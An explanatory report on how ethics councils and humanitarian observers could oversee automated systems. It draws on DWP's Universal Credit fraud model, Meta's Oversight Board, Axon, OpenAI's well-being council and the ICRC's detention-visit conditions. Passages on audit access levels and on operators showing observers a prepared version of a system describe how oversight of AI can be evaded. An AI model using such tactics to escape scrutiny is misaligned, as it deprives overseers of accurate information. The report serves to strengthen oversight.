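# Ethics councils and humanitarian observers as oversight bodies for automated systems

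## What ethics councils and humanitarian observers are

An ethics council is a standing group that reviews a system or project against stated values or rights and gives advice or binding decisions. A humanitarian observer is an independent person or organisation that checks on site how those in charge treat people. The best-known examples are the delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who visit prisoners. Both can also oversee automated systems, which are software or machines that use rules or a trained model to make decisions, prepare them, or act. An automated system is autonomous when it acts without a person approving each step.

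In Britain, for example, people who claim Universal Credit, a benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to live on until their first regular payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent. DWP is the operator, meaning the company, authority or armed force that runs the system under review. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, describes the procedure. High-risk requests go to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the risk score or learn that the model picked the case, and the department mixes in a control group of other requests to guard against bias. In the financial year 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

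An ethics council would begin with the model's purpose and the alternatives to it, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a decent case on both. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), says that doing nothing would leave public money open to theft, that checking everybody before payment would burden every honest claimant, and that the model finds fraud risk about three times as well as random selection. But the model's direct savings are small. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports a letter to MPs in which the department's top official put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that employees rejected. He credited the department's wider controls with preventing far larger losses. Journalists asked whether the model had earned back its cost, and the department did not say.

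A council would then ask about discrimination. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. DWP tested the model on age alone because too few of the claimants it flagged had answered the optional equality questions. In evidence that Trendall quotes, Amnesty International objected that the department may have built systems nobody can test for discrimination. A council with the power to block could make better data a condition of further use, while an advisory council could at least record the gap in testing.

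An oversight body would also have to establish exactly what officials mean by their terms. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it contained no referral figures. That can be true even if a model sends thousands of requests to staff for checking, depending on what "directly" means and whether a request for an advance counts as a claim.

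A humanitarian observer would watch employees handle referrals, noting what is on the screen and how long a decision takes. The observer would also ask people whose requests DWP declined what reason the department gave and how they managed until their first payment. DWP reports that a referral delays an approved advance by a median of one day, but the median does not show the longest waits. The department counts a referral as correct when the employee declines the request, so wrongly refusing honest people raises the model's measured accuracy. Detecting these errors requires an independent review of refused cases.

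### Origins and neighbouring bodies

Ethics councils developed from research ethics committees, which many American institutions call institutional review boards. These committees review plans for studies on human subjects to identify possible physical or psychological harm to participants. Technology companies have since set up similar bodies with varying authority. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, while Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leadership.

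Humanitarian observation developed in wars and prisons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has helped detainees since 1870. In an international armed conflict, the Geneva Conventions give it the right to visit prisoners of war and protected civilians. Elsewhere it needs the authorities' permission. In both cases it sets conditions before it will visit, including private talks with detainees, and it discusses its findings with the authorities in confidence. The right to visit concerns people in detention, so an observer who wants to inspect software will usually need the operator's consent or a domestic law that grants access.

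A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties under a statute, but councils and observers normally cannot. A court settles a dispute that somebody brings to it, usually after the harm has occurred, based on the evidence the parties produce.

An auditor tests specific claims against a set standard, often for a fee paid by the audited organisation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors of the leading AI companies to disclose their financial ties and to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the client. Even a financially independent auditor answers a narrow question. The National Audit Office, which audits British departments for Parliament, checks whether benefit money went where Parliament intended. In its *Report on Accounts* (2026), its head publishes an estimate of £3.7 billion that claimants missed through their own errors,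 but leaves it out of his formal criticism of the Department for Work and Pensions. Claimants had no legal entitlement to this money until they reported their circumstances. Leaving it out seems right as accounting, but a humanitarian observer would want to meet the people who went without.

The operator's own staff also supervise the system. DWP calls the employee's decision the ultimate safeguard, and a team inside the department monitors performance and fairness. These staff know far more about the system than any visitor, but they take their instructions from the operator. The employees who decide on advances also cannot tell a visitor which referrals came from the model.

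### Design review, observation and investigation

A design review takes place largely on paper, before the operator puts a system or a change into use. The reviewer reads the purpose, the rules, the list of inputs and the test results, which provide evidence about what the operator intends and how the system behaved in testing.

Observers follow real cases while the system is running. They collect counts, case files and people's accounts, which cover only the period and offices they observed.

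An investigation starts from a known harm, such as a refused advance and a missed rent payment, and works back to the version of the model that scored the request and the documents the employee had. It can establish what caused that harm, but somebody has to search other cases for the same pattern to find out how common the fault is.

Evidence about a model's design can be mistaken for evidence about its results. The IMA, a British body that monitors the rights of European citizens living in the UK, looked into reports that the advances model disadvantaged certain nationalities. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA says it is assured by data from DWP that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. This assurance concerns the model's design. DWP's statistics from live operation in 2024–25 show that the model referred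 non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. Both can be true because other inputs may correlate with nationality. The IMA also discussed the fairness assessment with DWP and closed the matter without further action.

Whether the difference in referrals is unfair depends on the standard used. Employees rejected referred requests from non-UK and UK nationals at the same rate. DWP treats the mismatch between non-UK nationals' higher referral rate and the equal rejection rate as a reason to retrain the model. Under another common standard, which requires flags to be right equally often in every group, the model needs no correction.

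*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American criminal courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Analysts who use different criteria can reach opposite verdicts from the same data, so a council helps observers if it decides which criterion to apply before they start work.

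### Four levels of technical access

An assessor is an outside technical examiner of an AI system, and an embedded assessor works temporarily inside the operator's organisation. What an assessor can establish depends heavily on their level of access. The right-hand column applies each level hypothetically to the advances model.

| Access | What the examiner gets | What the examiner could do with the advances model |
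|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else | Submit invented requests that differ only in the applicant's age, and compare the scores |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus a partial view of the inner workings, such as a model's written reasoning | See which features of a request pushed its score up |
| White-box | Full access to the model's internals, including its weights and architecture | Work out how the score responds to every feature |
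| Outside-the-box | Material around the system: source code, training data, internal test results, incident records and staff | Check whether the old fraud decisions in the training data were sound |

An examiner can have outside-the-box access without white-box access, and vice versa. For a fairly simple classifier trained on the outcomes of old cases, those cases are probably more useful to the examiner than the weights.

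According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers and civil society typically get black-box access, trusted third-party auditors grey-box, regulators grey-box or white-box, and the operator's own teams white-box. The public has less access than any of these to the advances model, since an outsider can hardly file invented claims with a live benefits service. Trendall counts 17 fields of the public register entry that DWP has withheld, including the architecture, the datasets and the model version.

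DWP says it withholds the model's list of features and the scale of its use because the details could help fraudsters. This reason is persuasive for the features, because anyone who knew them could write requests to slip past the model, but it seems weaker for the scale of use. Secrecy also kept an earlier internal analysis from the public until the Public Law Project, a charity, obtained it under freedom-of-information rules. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

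### Why automation makes observation harder

A delegate in a prison can walk through the cells and talk to whoever is there, but an observer can't visit the scoring of a benefit request, which happens on a server. The claimant notices a refusal or a wait. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, points out that a flagged welfare recipient rarely gets to see the score, let alone the data behind it. An observer therefore has to reconstruct what happened from logs and compare it with what the claimant remembers. Learning even the basic steps of the process can take years. The legal campaigners at Foxglove began looking into a DWP fraud algorithm in 2021 with a coalition of disabled people in Manchester. Their main findings after three years, reported in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, are that the software gives each claimant a risk score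 and that cases then go to human agents.

Software also changes between visits. DWP retrains the advances model when its performance drops or a fairness check finds disparities, and in July 2025 it promised to do so. A year later it sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The department withholds the model's version, so readers of the public register cannot tell whether the model the IMA asked about in 2026 is the one behind the 2024–25 statistics. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks".

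The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) lists one machine learning model in use at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and four more in development and testing. By late 2026, the department was testing a model that helps choose which existing claims to re-examine, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

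A software fault can harm more people than one careless official because it repeats wherever the same conditions occur. Gilman (2026) groups Michigan's MiDAS, Australia's Robodebt and the Dutch child benefit scandal as harms of automated adjudication. O'Sullivan writes that the Dutch authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

*Algorytm niesłusznie odbiera zasiłki. Ciemna strona brytyjskich świadczeń*, published by Polish Express and citing *The Guardian*, reports that the British tax authority wrongly stopped child benefit for 17,048 of the 23,794 parents it checked in a data-driven drive against fraud. One parent had missed a flight because a child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Another had gone abroad to collect her husband's remains, and the records did not show her return.

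Anyone who opened a few files would notice an error rate like that, but rarer faults are harder to find. If a fault spoiled one decision in 500, it would affect about 2,800 people over 1.4 million advances, yet an observer who read 50 files at random would have only about a one in ten chance of seeing even one case (1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095).

Visitors may also see something other than what the public gets. A prison governor who wants to mislead a delegate has to clean up a wing and coach the inmates, whereas an operator can easily keep a second copy of its software, or a folder of well-chosen cases, to show observers. A scripted channel shows observers only the cases, answers, people or software version that the operator has prepared for them. The ordinary channel is how the people affected by a system, or its normal users, encounter it.

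A department may have legitimate reasons to control what its overseer sees. The data DWP showed the IMA, partly during a site visit, was classified, so DWP could hardly have put it online. But the IMA's published summary doesn't mention the IMA selecting its own cases or testing the model, so a reader cannot tell how far its assurance depends on what DWP chose to show. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance and say that auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

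The ordinary channel is slower but requires less from the operator. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes a project on how claimants experience the reviews in which DWP rechecks Universal Credit claims. Researchers at York Law School have worked on it for two years with a group that trains benefits advisers. IBTimes UK reports that their research found payment errors in 21% of reviews, close to the National Audit Office's figure of 20% for 2024–25. Finding out how reviews affect the roughly four in five claimants with no payment error requires asking them.

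## Setting up an ethics council that can act

The founders of an ethics council decide most of what it will later be able to do. They choose its remit and legal form, who appoints and removes its members, and where its money comes from. They also decide what information it may see, whether it can start a review without being asked, whether its decisions bind the operator, and whether the operator has to respond to it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers most of these options for companies that build advanced AI. Public bodies face similar choices when they set up, for example, a police ethics committee or the guidance board for the EU's travel-authorisation system. Evidence on how each option works in practice is limited because most of it comes from a few company councils, several of which did not last long.

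### Remit

A council can advise the company's directors, oversee the release of models and research, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or act as a contact for whistleblowers. One council can do several of these jobs. Overseeing releases looks like the most valuable, because the company can still hold back a faulty system at that point. For the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the equivalent would be overseeing the decision to start using a model or to extend it to new claims. A review of risk management can find faults that affect many products, but it takes a lot of time and expertise that few council members have. Interpreting principles does little unless the company has published them and its staff take them seriously.

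A council can also make things worse. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the council's work. This is a problem when part-time members only have time for a quick check, so the remit should state how thorough the council's checks are.

Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, had an 11-member AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board for three years. In June 2022, without first consulting the board, the company announced that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for use in schools. Nine members publicly resigned, which effectively ended the board. Axon halted the drone plan as they left, so the protest may well have worked, but the members could not use it again. Later that year Axon announced a successor, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products. If the old board's remit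 had required Axon to bring every new weapon to it before any announcement, the members could have objected while still on the board.

### Legal form

An internal council consists of employees, who know whom to ask and understand how the company works. But senior managers can dissolve the council at any time, and a member who argues against a profitable product has little protection. Still, the internal Institutional Review Committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the laboratory's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

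An external council is a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company. The contract can oblige the company to follow the council's decisions, and the members depend less on the company's goodwill. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such an arrangement because it takes power away from them. Meta did accept one for its Oversight Board. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, and the trust funds a limited liability company that has contracts with the Board's members.

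A council can have outside members and still not be external in this legal sense. DeepMind's medical arm, DeepMind Health, appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers in 2016, and the panel published critical annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind its hospital app would move to Google, and the panel ended. The panel had been free to criticise, but it depended on a business unit that its owner could reorganise at will.

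### Appointing and removing members

A company's directors can appoint the first members, as Axon's did, or leave the choice to a formation committee with more time to look into the candidates. Schuett and colleagues usually prefer a committee, and Google's experience supports that preference. In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times a year and publish a report on their discussions. Employees petitioned Google to remove two controversial members, and a third, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at the council's setup. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had given any advice.

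Meta used a formation committee for its Oversight Board, but a founding member writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that the company still chose many of the first members, including the writer. The Board now recruits its own members. This seems the better long-run arrangement, since an operator that fills each vacancy can gradually change a council's direction without dismissing anyone. The founding member thinks the Board still has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe, and would add young people, everyday users and the workers who label data for AI systems. A council for DWP's advances model could reasonably reserve seats for claimants and benefits advisers.

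Members of Meta's Board serve three-year terms, which the Board can renew twice. Schuett and colleagues would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of how they decided a case. Short terms can undermine that protection if the operator controls renewals.

Departures also need a public record. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, presented a council of outside specialists in mental health and child development. EMARKETER's *Well-being meets Wild West* counted eight members at the launch. OpenAI's page, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), later listed six, with no explanation for the difference. Two members may have left over a disagreement or for a routine reason, but outsiders cannot tell which.

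### Money

Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 in a year with two official meetings. It also covered their travel costs. An outside organisation, the Policing Project, did research for the board and drafted its reports. Meta's Board is a far larger operation, and its members reportedly earn six-figure salaries for part-time work. Unpaid service can work for a council that meets occasionally, but it is unlikely to work for one that has to read case files every week.

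The source of a council's money matters at least as much as the amount. A company that pays a council directly can threaten to stop when it dislikes the advice. Philanthropists could pay instead, though they may lose interest. Meta has funded the Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust it cannot revoke. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years, states that Meta cannot withdraw committed money if it disagrees with a decision.

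This protects money already in the trust, but Meta can still decline to add more. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* lists $130 million at the launch in 2020, $150 million in 2022, and a 2024 commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, planned further cuts, and might stop paying after 2028. The following month, Board co-chair Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced a top-up that would secure the Board's operations through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* puts the top-up at $13 million, less than half of one year's minimum under the 2024 commitment. Because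 the top-up adds to whatever the trust still holds, it doesn't reveal the Board's yearly budget, but it is consistent with Platformer's account of a shrinking one.

The founding member who wrote in Just Security proposed that a whole industry pay into a public interest fund. No single company could then defund its overseer, but the fund would require an agreement among competitors or a law, and neither seems likely soon.

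### The right to information

Without a right to information, a council sees only what the operator sends. Schuett and colleagues note that a company may withhold material, deliver it late, stress the favourable parts, or bury important information in a long document, sometimes without meaning to. Management reports may be too optimistic, and whistleblowers' reports too pessimistic. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to provide the most objective material, and they advise councils to check sources against each other. Useful rights would include formal requests for documents with a deadline, private conversations with staff, and a budget for outside experts.

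Even a well-funded council can lack the information it needs. In its five-year report the Oversight Board concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". Meta has a programme called cross-check, under which employees review a post or account of an important organisation before the company takes action against it. In 2026 Meta wrongly removed an Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. The Board had already examined cross-check and pressed Meta to correct its bias, but in a public statement that October its co-chairs (Oversight Board, 2026) wrote that it was still unclear why the programme had not covered the movement's accounts.

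For the DWP advances model, a council would need at least the list of features, the model's version history and a sample of refused requests chosen by the council. DWP's worry about helping fraudsters is a good reason to require members to keep the features secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the features from them.

### Starting a review unasked

A council may meet on fixed dates, at the operator's request, when its own members see a need, or before certain events, such as the release of a new model. Operators can fairly object to members calling meetings without limit, because each review takes up staff time and the council could pursue its members' pet issues. But a council that can meet only at the operator's request can't respond to an emergency the operator doesn't want to discuss. A list of events that trigger a review addresses most of both sides' concerns, provided the members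 can also call a meeting themselves.

Meta's Board takes appeals from users as well as referrals from the company, and it chooses which cases to hear. Users' appeals have become more important because, according to Platformer's sources, Meta has been sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions. Meta can still make large policy changes before the Board reviews them. In January 2025 it began to dismantle its American fact-checking programme and relax its rules on contentious topics. The Board rebuked Meta in April, when the changes were already under way. Meta later asked the Board for advice on expanding Community Notes, the user-written comments that replaced the fact-checkers, to other countries.

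In an essay in Just Security, the founding member calls for a mandate to anticipate risks, arguing that waiting for individual complaints is too slow for AI. People also can't appeal unless they know that a system has harmed them. Those flagged by the advances model don't find out, so a council that depended on their appeals might never hear about the model.

### Binding or advisory

A contract can make an external council's decisions binding on a company. The company can still break the contract, but the worst legal consequence is a claim against it. Founders can also write in an override, for instance by letting the company's directors reject a decision by the same majority the council reached. An advisory council has to rely on publicity, threats to resign, and support from employees or shareholders.

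When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board they knew of that could bind a company. It has issued more than 200 decisions on whether Meta must remove or restore particular content. For example, it ordered Meta to restore a post showing the assassination of a mayoral candidate in Mexico and overturned the removal of the Taiwanese authorities' anti-scam video. The Board's wider recommendations, on rules and automated systems, do not bind Meta.

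Two members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), now recommend the model to AI companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They ask for irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, members from around the world who can't be removed without cause, and published reasons for every decision. The body's founding terms should separate binding decisions from advice and oblige the company to respond publicly to both. They also want standards that a company can't change for convenience, such as human rights law or a charter it has committed to in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed why this matters in February 2026, when it dropped from its safety policy a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist explained that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. That may be true, but people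 make commitments in order to withstand that kind of pressure.

Anthropic already has a different kind of outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. In principle this gives the trustees more power than any ethics council has, because directors can replace the company's managers. Yoshino and Lemos object that the trust's governing agreement is secret, that trustees serve for only one year, and that shareholders can override the trust under powers that outsiders barely understand.

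Both authors have an obvious stake in the Oversight Board's reputation, and their experience of binding decisions comes from cases that placed little burden on Meta. Restoring one post takes moments, while blocking a new model could set an AI company back months and lose it a large amount of revenue, so a company that accepts binding rulings on posts may refuse them on models. An AI company could probably accept binding rulings on individual disputes, such as the suspension of a user's account. For releases, a power to delay that the directors can override with a written justification seems more attainable than a permanent veto. A government department could use a similar rule and require the minister to sign the override.

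### A duty to answer

An operator can ignore advice without consequence if nobody expects a reply. A duty to answer in public is easy to grant, and it lets outsiders see when the operator breaches it by staying silent. OpenAI has not accepted such a duty for its well-being council. It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings but said that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

Meta must respond publicly to every recommendation from its Oversight Board. By the end of 2025 it had responded to 326, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). According to the Board's five-year report, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations, but Yoshino and Lemos describe the same share as those Meta adopted "either whole or in part". Both figures are the Board's own count, and the 75% includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part.

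A company can adopt a recommendation but leave out the part that matters most. After Brazil's presidential election of October 2022, the Board asked Meta for a framework to evaluate its work on elections, including public metrics. Meta adopted a framework for handling content during elections. But in October 2026, after Meta's systems had wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, the Board's co-chairs complained that the company still published no metrics showing how well its enforcement works. Meta often cites counts of activity, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but these can rise whether or not the removals were right.

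The operator's duty to answer the council should set a deadline and require the operator to mark each point as accepted, partly accepted or refused. For anything partly accepted, the operator should name what it left out. Meta's Oversight Board has a committee that tracks what Meta does after it answers, and any council could copy this.

### OpenAI's council and the "adult mode"

OpenAI's well-being council is a recent example of a body with purely advisory power. In October 2025 chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an "adult mode" for erotic conversation, planned for release in December. The account of what followed inside the council comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. According to *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, Hindustan Times' reprint of the Journal's report, members had already voiced strong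 reservations when OpenAI told them that it was going ahead. At a meeting in January 2026 they unanimously opposed the plan, though the accounts of the meeting mention no formal vote. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access to the erotic content.

Data supported the second fear. OpenAI's system for estimating a user's age at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let millions of them through. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be foolproof. The company also had an argument from principle, as some of its staff thought that banning erotica for adults rested on the same logic as older bans on gay and transgender content.

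In early March OpenAI postponed the feature, saying that other products had priority. Later that month it confirmed to the Financial Times that it had shelved the plan indefinitely.

The council's objection is well attested, though only by anonymous sources, and the outcome is public, but the evidence that the objection caused the outcome is much weaker. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisers among those whose pushback ended the project. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* names only employees and investors, and adds that OpenAI reportedly had trouble training models for a kind of content they had previously avoided. OpenAI kept to its plan for weeks after the January meeting, which suggests that the council's opposition was not enough by itself. It may have given employees and investors better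 arguments, or the project may have been failing anyway.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics speak of ethics washing when a company uses ethical principles, or a council that interprets them, mainly for public relations. They can point to Google, which dropped its council at the first serious trouble, and to Axon, which bypassed its board on a highly contentious product and then created a new board with a narrower task. Meta's case is harder for both critics and defenders of such councils to use. In March 2026 Turner, writing for the company, called the Oversight Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" and said regulators around the world were looking to it. Two weeks later Platformer reported that Meta might stop paying for it.

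A council can still be useful if the company wanted good publicity from it. Schuett and colleagues count credibility among the advantages of an external board, and a board is credible because it can embarrass or overrule the company. A better test than the company's motive is whether it ever gave up something valuable because of the council.

Defenders of advisory councils can point to companies that followed advice they could have refused. In 2019, Axon accepted its board's advice not to put face recognition on police body cameras. Meta made several changes after recommendations from its Oversight Board. During the Iranian protests of 2022, Meta's moderators treated a slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei" as a threat against the country's supreme leader. The Board argued that protesters meant "down with Khamenei". Meta then allowed the slogan, and the number of Instagram posts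 containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The Board also persuaded Meta to loosen its rule on "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. The number of daily posts that contained the word and drew over 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%.

The Board produced these figures itself by comparing periods before and after a change. News events alter how often people write such words, so the percentages may overstate or understate the effect. But Meta did change the rules, and the changes reached far more people than the Board's binding rulings on single posts. Some recommendations also required substantial engineering. Since early 2025, Meta has let users who commit a first minor violation avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson, and nearly 3 million people started one within three months.

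On this evidence, the charge is not true of councils in general. It is more plausible for expensive decisions, where there are few examples of a council clearly prevailing.

Researchers would have better evidence if they sorted a council's recommendations by how much each would burden the operator. Meta could have reached 75% even if it had refused every burdensome recommendation. Comparing Meta with other companies would also help. If platforms without a board relaxed the same rule at the same time, public pressure probably explains the change better than the Board's advice does. Researchers could also check whether an operator cuts a council's budget or sends it fewer cases soon after an unwelcome decision. The cuts at Meta don't settle this, because the company was also looking for savings to pay for its AI data centres.

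Records of the operator's deliberations would be the most direct evidence. For the adult mode, these would include the release plan from before the January meeting, the council's advice, and the reasons OpenAI's managers gave each other in March for shelving the mode. Few operators will publish such records voluntarily, but a council can at least publish its own advice and the date it was given, if its founders secured that right at the start.

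## Agreeing on access before the work starts

Observers need agreed terms as much as councils do, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) settles its terms with the detaining authorities before the first visit. Later conventions against torture gave their own visiting bodies the same terms, according to *Protection of detainees* (Aeschlimann, 2005), an account of the ICRC's methods by the then head of its protection division.

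### The ICRC's five conditions

The ICRC treats five conditions as non-negotiable. Delegates must be able to reach every detainee covered by the Geneva Conventions or the access agreement, so the authorities can't present only the prisoners they have treated well. Delegates must also be able to enter all premises used by or for detainees, including punishment cells and interrogation rooms. Otherwise the authorities could hide a detainee in a locked wing during the visit.

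Delegates choose which detainees to interview and speak to them in private. They also pick the place, such as a cell or the exercise yard, so that guards and other prisoners can't overhear. They pass on what a detainee told them only if the detainee agrees. The Geneva Convention of 1929 required private interviews only as a general rule. The 1949 Conventions allowed no exceptions, partly because of a delegate's escorted visit to the Nazi camp at Theresienstadt in 1944.

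The authorities must let delegates return as often as necessary. Aeschlimann writes that a single visit has few lasting effects, and that delegates need to see the same people again to check that nobody has punished them for talking. The authorities must also supply a full list of detainees or let the ICRC compile one. With a list, delegates can follow each person through transfers and notice when someone disappears.

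Surprise visits are not among the five conditions. The ICRC negotiates them separately, along with automatic notice of arrests, transfers and releases.

### When the authorities refuse

The ICRC usually needs the authorities' consent to visit detainees, because its treaty right to visit covers only international armed conflicts. In 2005, about three quarters of the settings where it visited detainees were not armed conflicts. Governments agree partly because the visits bring expertise and give them a favourable image, and partly because the ICRC keeps its findings confidential.

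Governments have also evaded the treaty right, for example by denying that a conflict was international or by insisting on negotiating access they already owed. If the authorities break the agreed procedure, the ICRC may suspend its visits until they renew their commitment. It does not comment on detention conditions it has not seen. This rule protects its credibility, but it also lets a government avoid the ICRC's criticism by keeping delegates out.

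Israel has allowed no ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees since Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and stopped supplying lists of the people it held. Gulf Times' *Israel top court strikes down ban on ICRC prison visits* (2026) reports that the state argued security required the suspension until all Israeli hostages had returned. Hamas had not let the ICRC visit any of the 251 hostages, and critics accused the ICRC of failing to press for visits. The anger is understandable, but the Geneva Conventions protect detainees regardless of how the other side behaves.

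Four Israeli rights groups petitioned the Supreme Court, which ruled for them unanimously on 3 June 2026. The judges found that the blanket ban had no adequate basis in Israeli or international law. In *Justice Delayed, Justice Denied?*, the legal scholars Shany and Cohen (2026) call the ruling belated.

In July the prison service issued new rules that apply for six months. Israel National News' *Haaretz against Ben Gvir* (2026) reports that they allow one visit a quarter, to prisoners on a list of only five names. Each meeting may last at most half an hour, and the prison's commander can cut it short. The rules exclude prisoners in isolation, those under investigation and those the service classes as particularly dangerous.

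These terms conflict with the ICRC's conditions on reaching all detainees, choosing whom to interview and returning as often as necessary. They also keep delegates away from people in isolation and under investigation, who are probably among those most at risk of abuse. If the cap covers the whole prison system, delegates could meet at most 20 prisoners a year. Palestinian prisoners' organisations estimated the total number of prisoners at about 9,300 in October, according to Libnanews' *Palestinian prisoners*.

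On 9 September ICRC delegates toured parts of an Israeli military detention facility but met no detainees. The ICRC (2026) called this a step in the right direction. In October it confirmed that Israel had sent it a list of names. Yohanan's *For first time since Oct. 7, Red Cross confirms it received list* describes this as Israel's first complete information about detainees from Gaza since the war began, although a Palestinian association for missing persons called the list incomplete. In early November the ICRC was still negotiating and had not resumed its visits. IsraelInfo's *БАГАЦ отказался отменять жесткие ограничения ШАБАС на визиты Красного Креста* reports that the Supreme Court has since declined to intervene against the July rules and closed the contempt proceedings.

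The petitioners won a ruling that visits must resume, but the prison service still decided how many there would be, with whom and for how long. Anyone negotiating access to an automated system should get such details in writing.

### The same conditions for an automated system

The table below applies the ICRC's conditions to software. This is an analogy, not ICRC doctrine, because the ICRC wrote the conditions for people in custody.

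| ICRC condition | Equivalent for an automated system | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| All detainees | Every deployment and every version in use, including trials | The operator presenting only its best-behaved version |
| All premises | Every environment where the system runs: testing, live service, internal use, contractors' servers | The operator moving a troublesome system outside the agreement |
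| Private interviews with people the delegates choose | Unsupervised talks with staff and affected people whom the observer selects | Coached answers, and silence out of fear for a job or a benefit |
| Repeat visits | Re-examination after updates, and renewed contact with the same people | Outdated findings, and reprisals that nobody notices |
| A list of those held | A complete register of systems, versions and decisions | Systems and cases that nobody outside knows to ask about |

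The wording of an access agreement affects which models a council has the right to see. If the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave a council access to "the advances model", the council would have no right to see the model that DWP has been testing on existing claims. Access to "all models that select claimants for checks" would give it that right.

Re-examination needs a workable trigger because some operators change their software every day. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors attach conditions to each finding and treat the finding as expired once those conditions no longer hold. They would combine periodic deep assessments with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Retraining would be an obvious trigger for the advances model.

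The analogy fails in several ways. A detainee can tell a delegate what happened to him, but an observer has to test a model's account of its own workings like any other output. Relatives notice when a prisoner disappears, whereas a claimant cannot tell that a department has left a model off its register. A detainee can also refuse an interview, while a complete file of decisions exposes the private details of people who were never asked for consent.

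An assessor with white-box access could copy a model's weights and leak the whole system, a risk that has no equivalent in a prison visit. The ICRC also has treaties and 150 years of practice behind it, so a government loses some standing if the delegates withdraw, whereas a software company might be relieved to see a troublesome council go.

### Matching questions to access

An observer should settle the question before asking for access, because many questions about an automated system don't require a view inside the model.

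| Question | Least access likely to settle it | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat two groups differently on average? | Many black-box queries, or the decision records | Whether the difference is justified |
| Does one detail, such as age, change the result? | Black-box queries in pairs that differ only in that detail | How often such cases arise in real life |
| Did the operator's reported answer come from the query the observer sent? | Raw scores and the model's internal layers | Whether the operator faked the internals too |
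| Why did this person's request fail? | Logs, the model version in use that day, and the papers the employee saw | How common the fault is |
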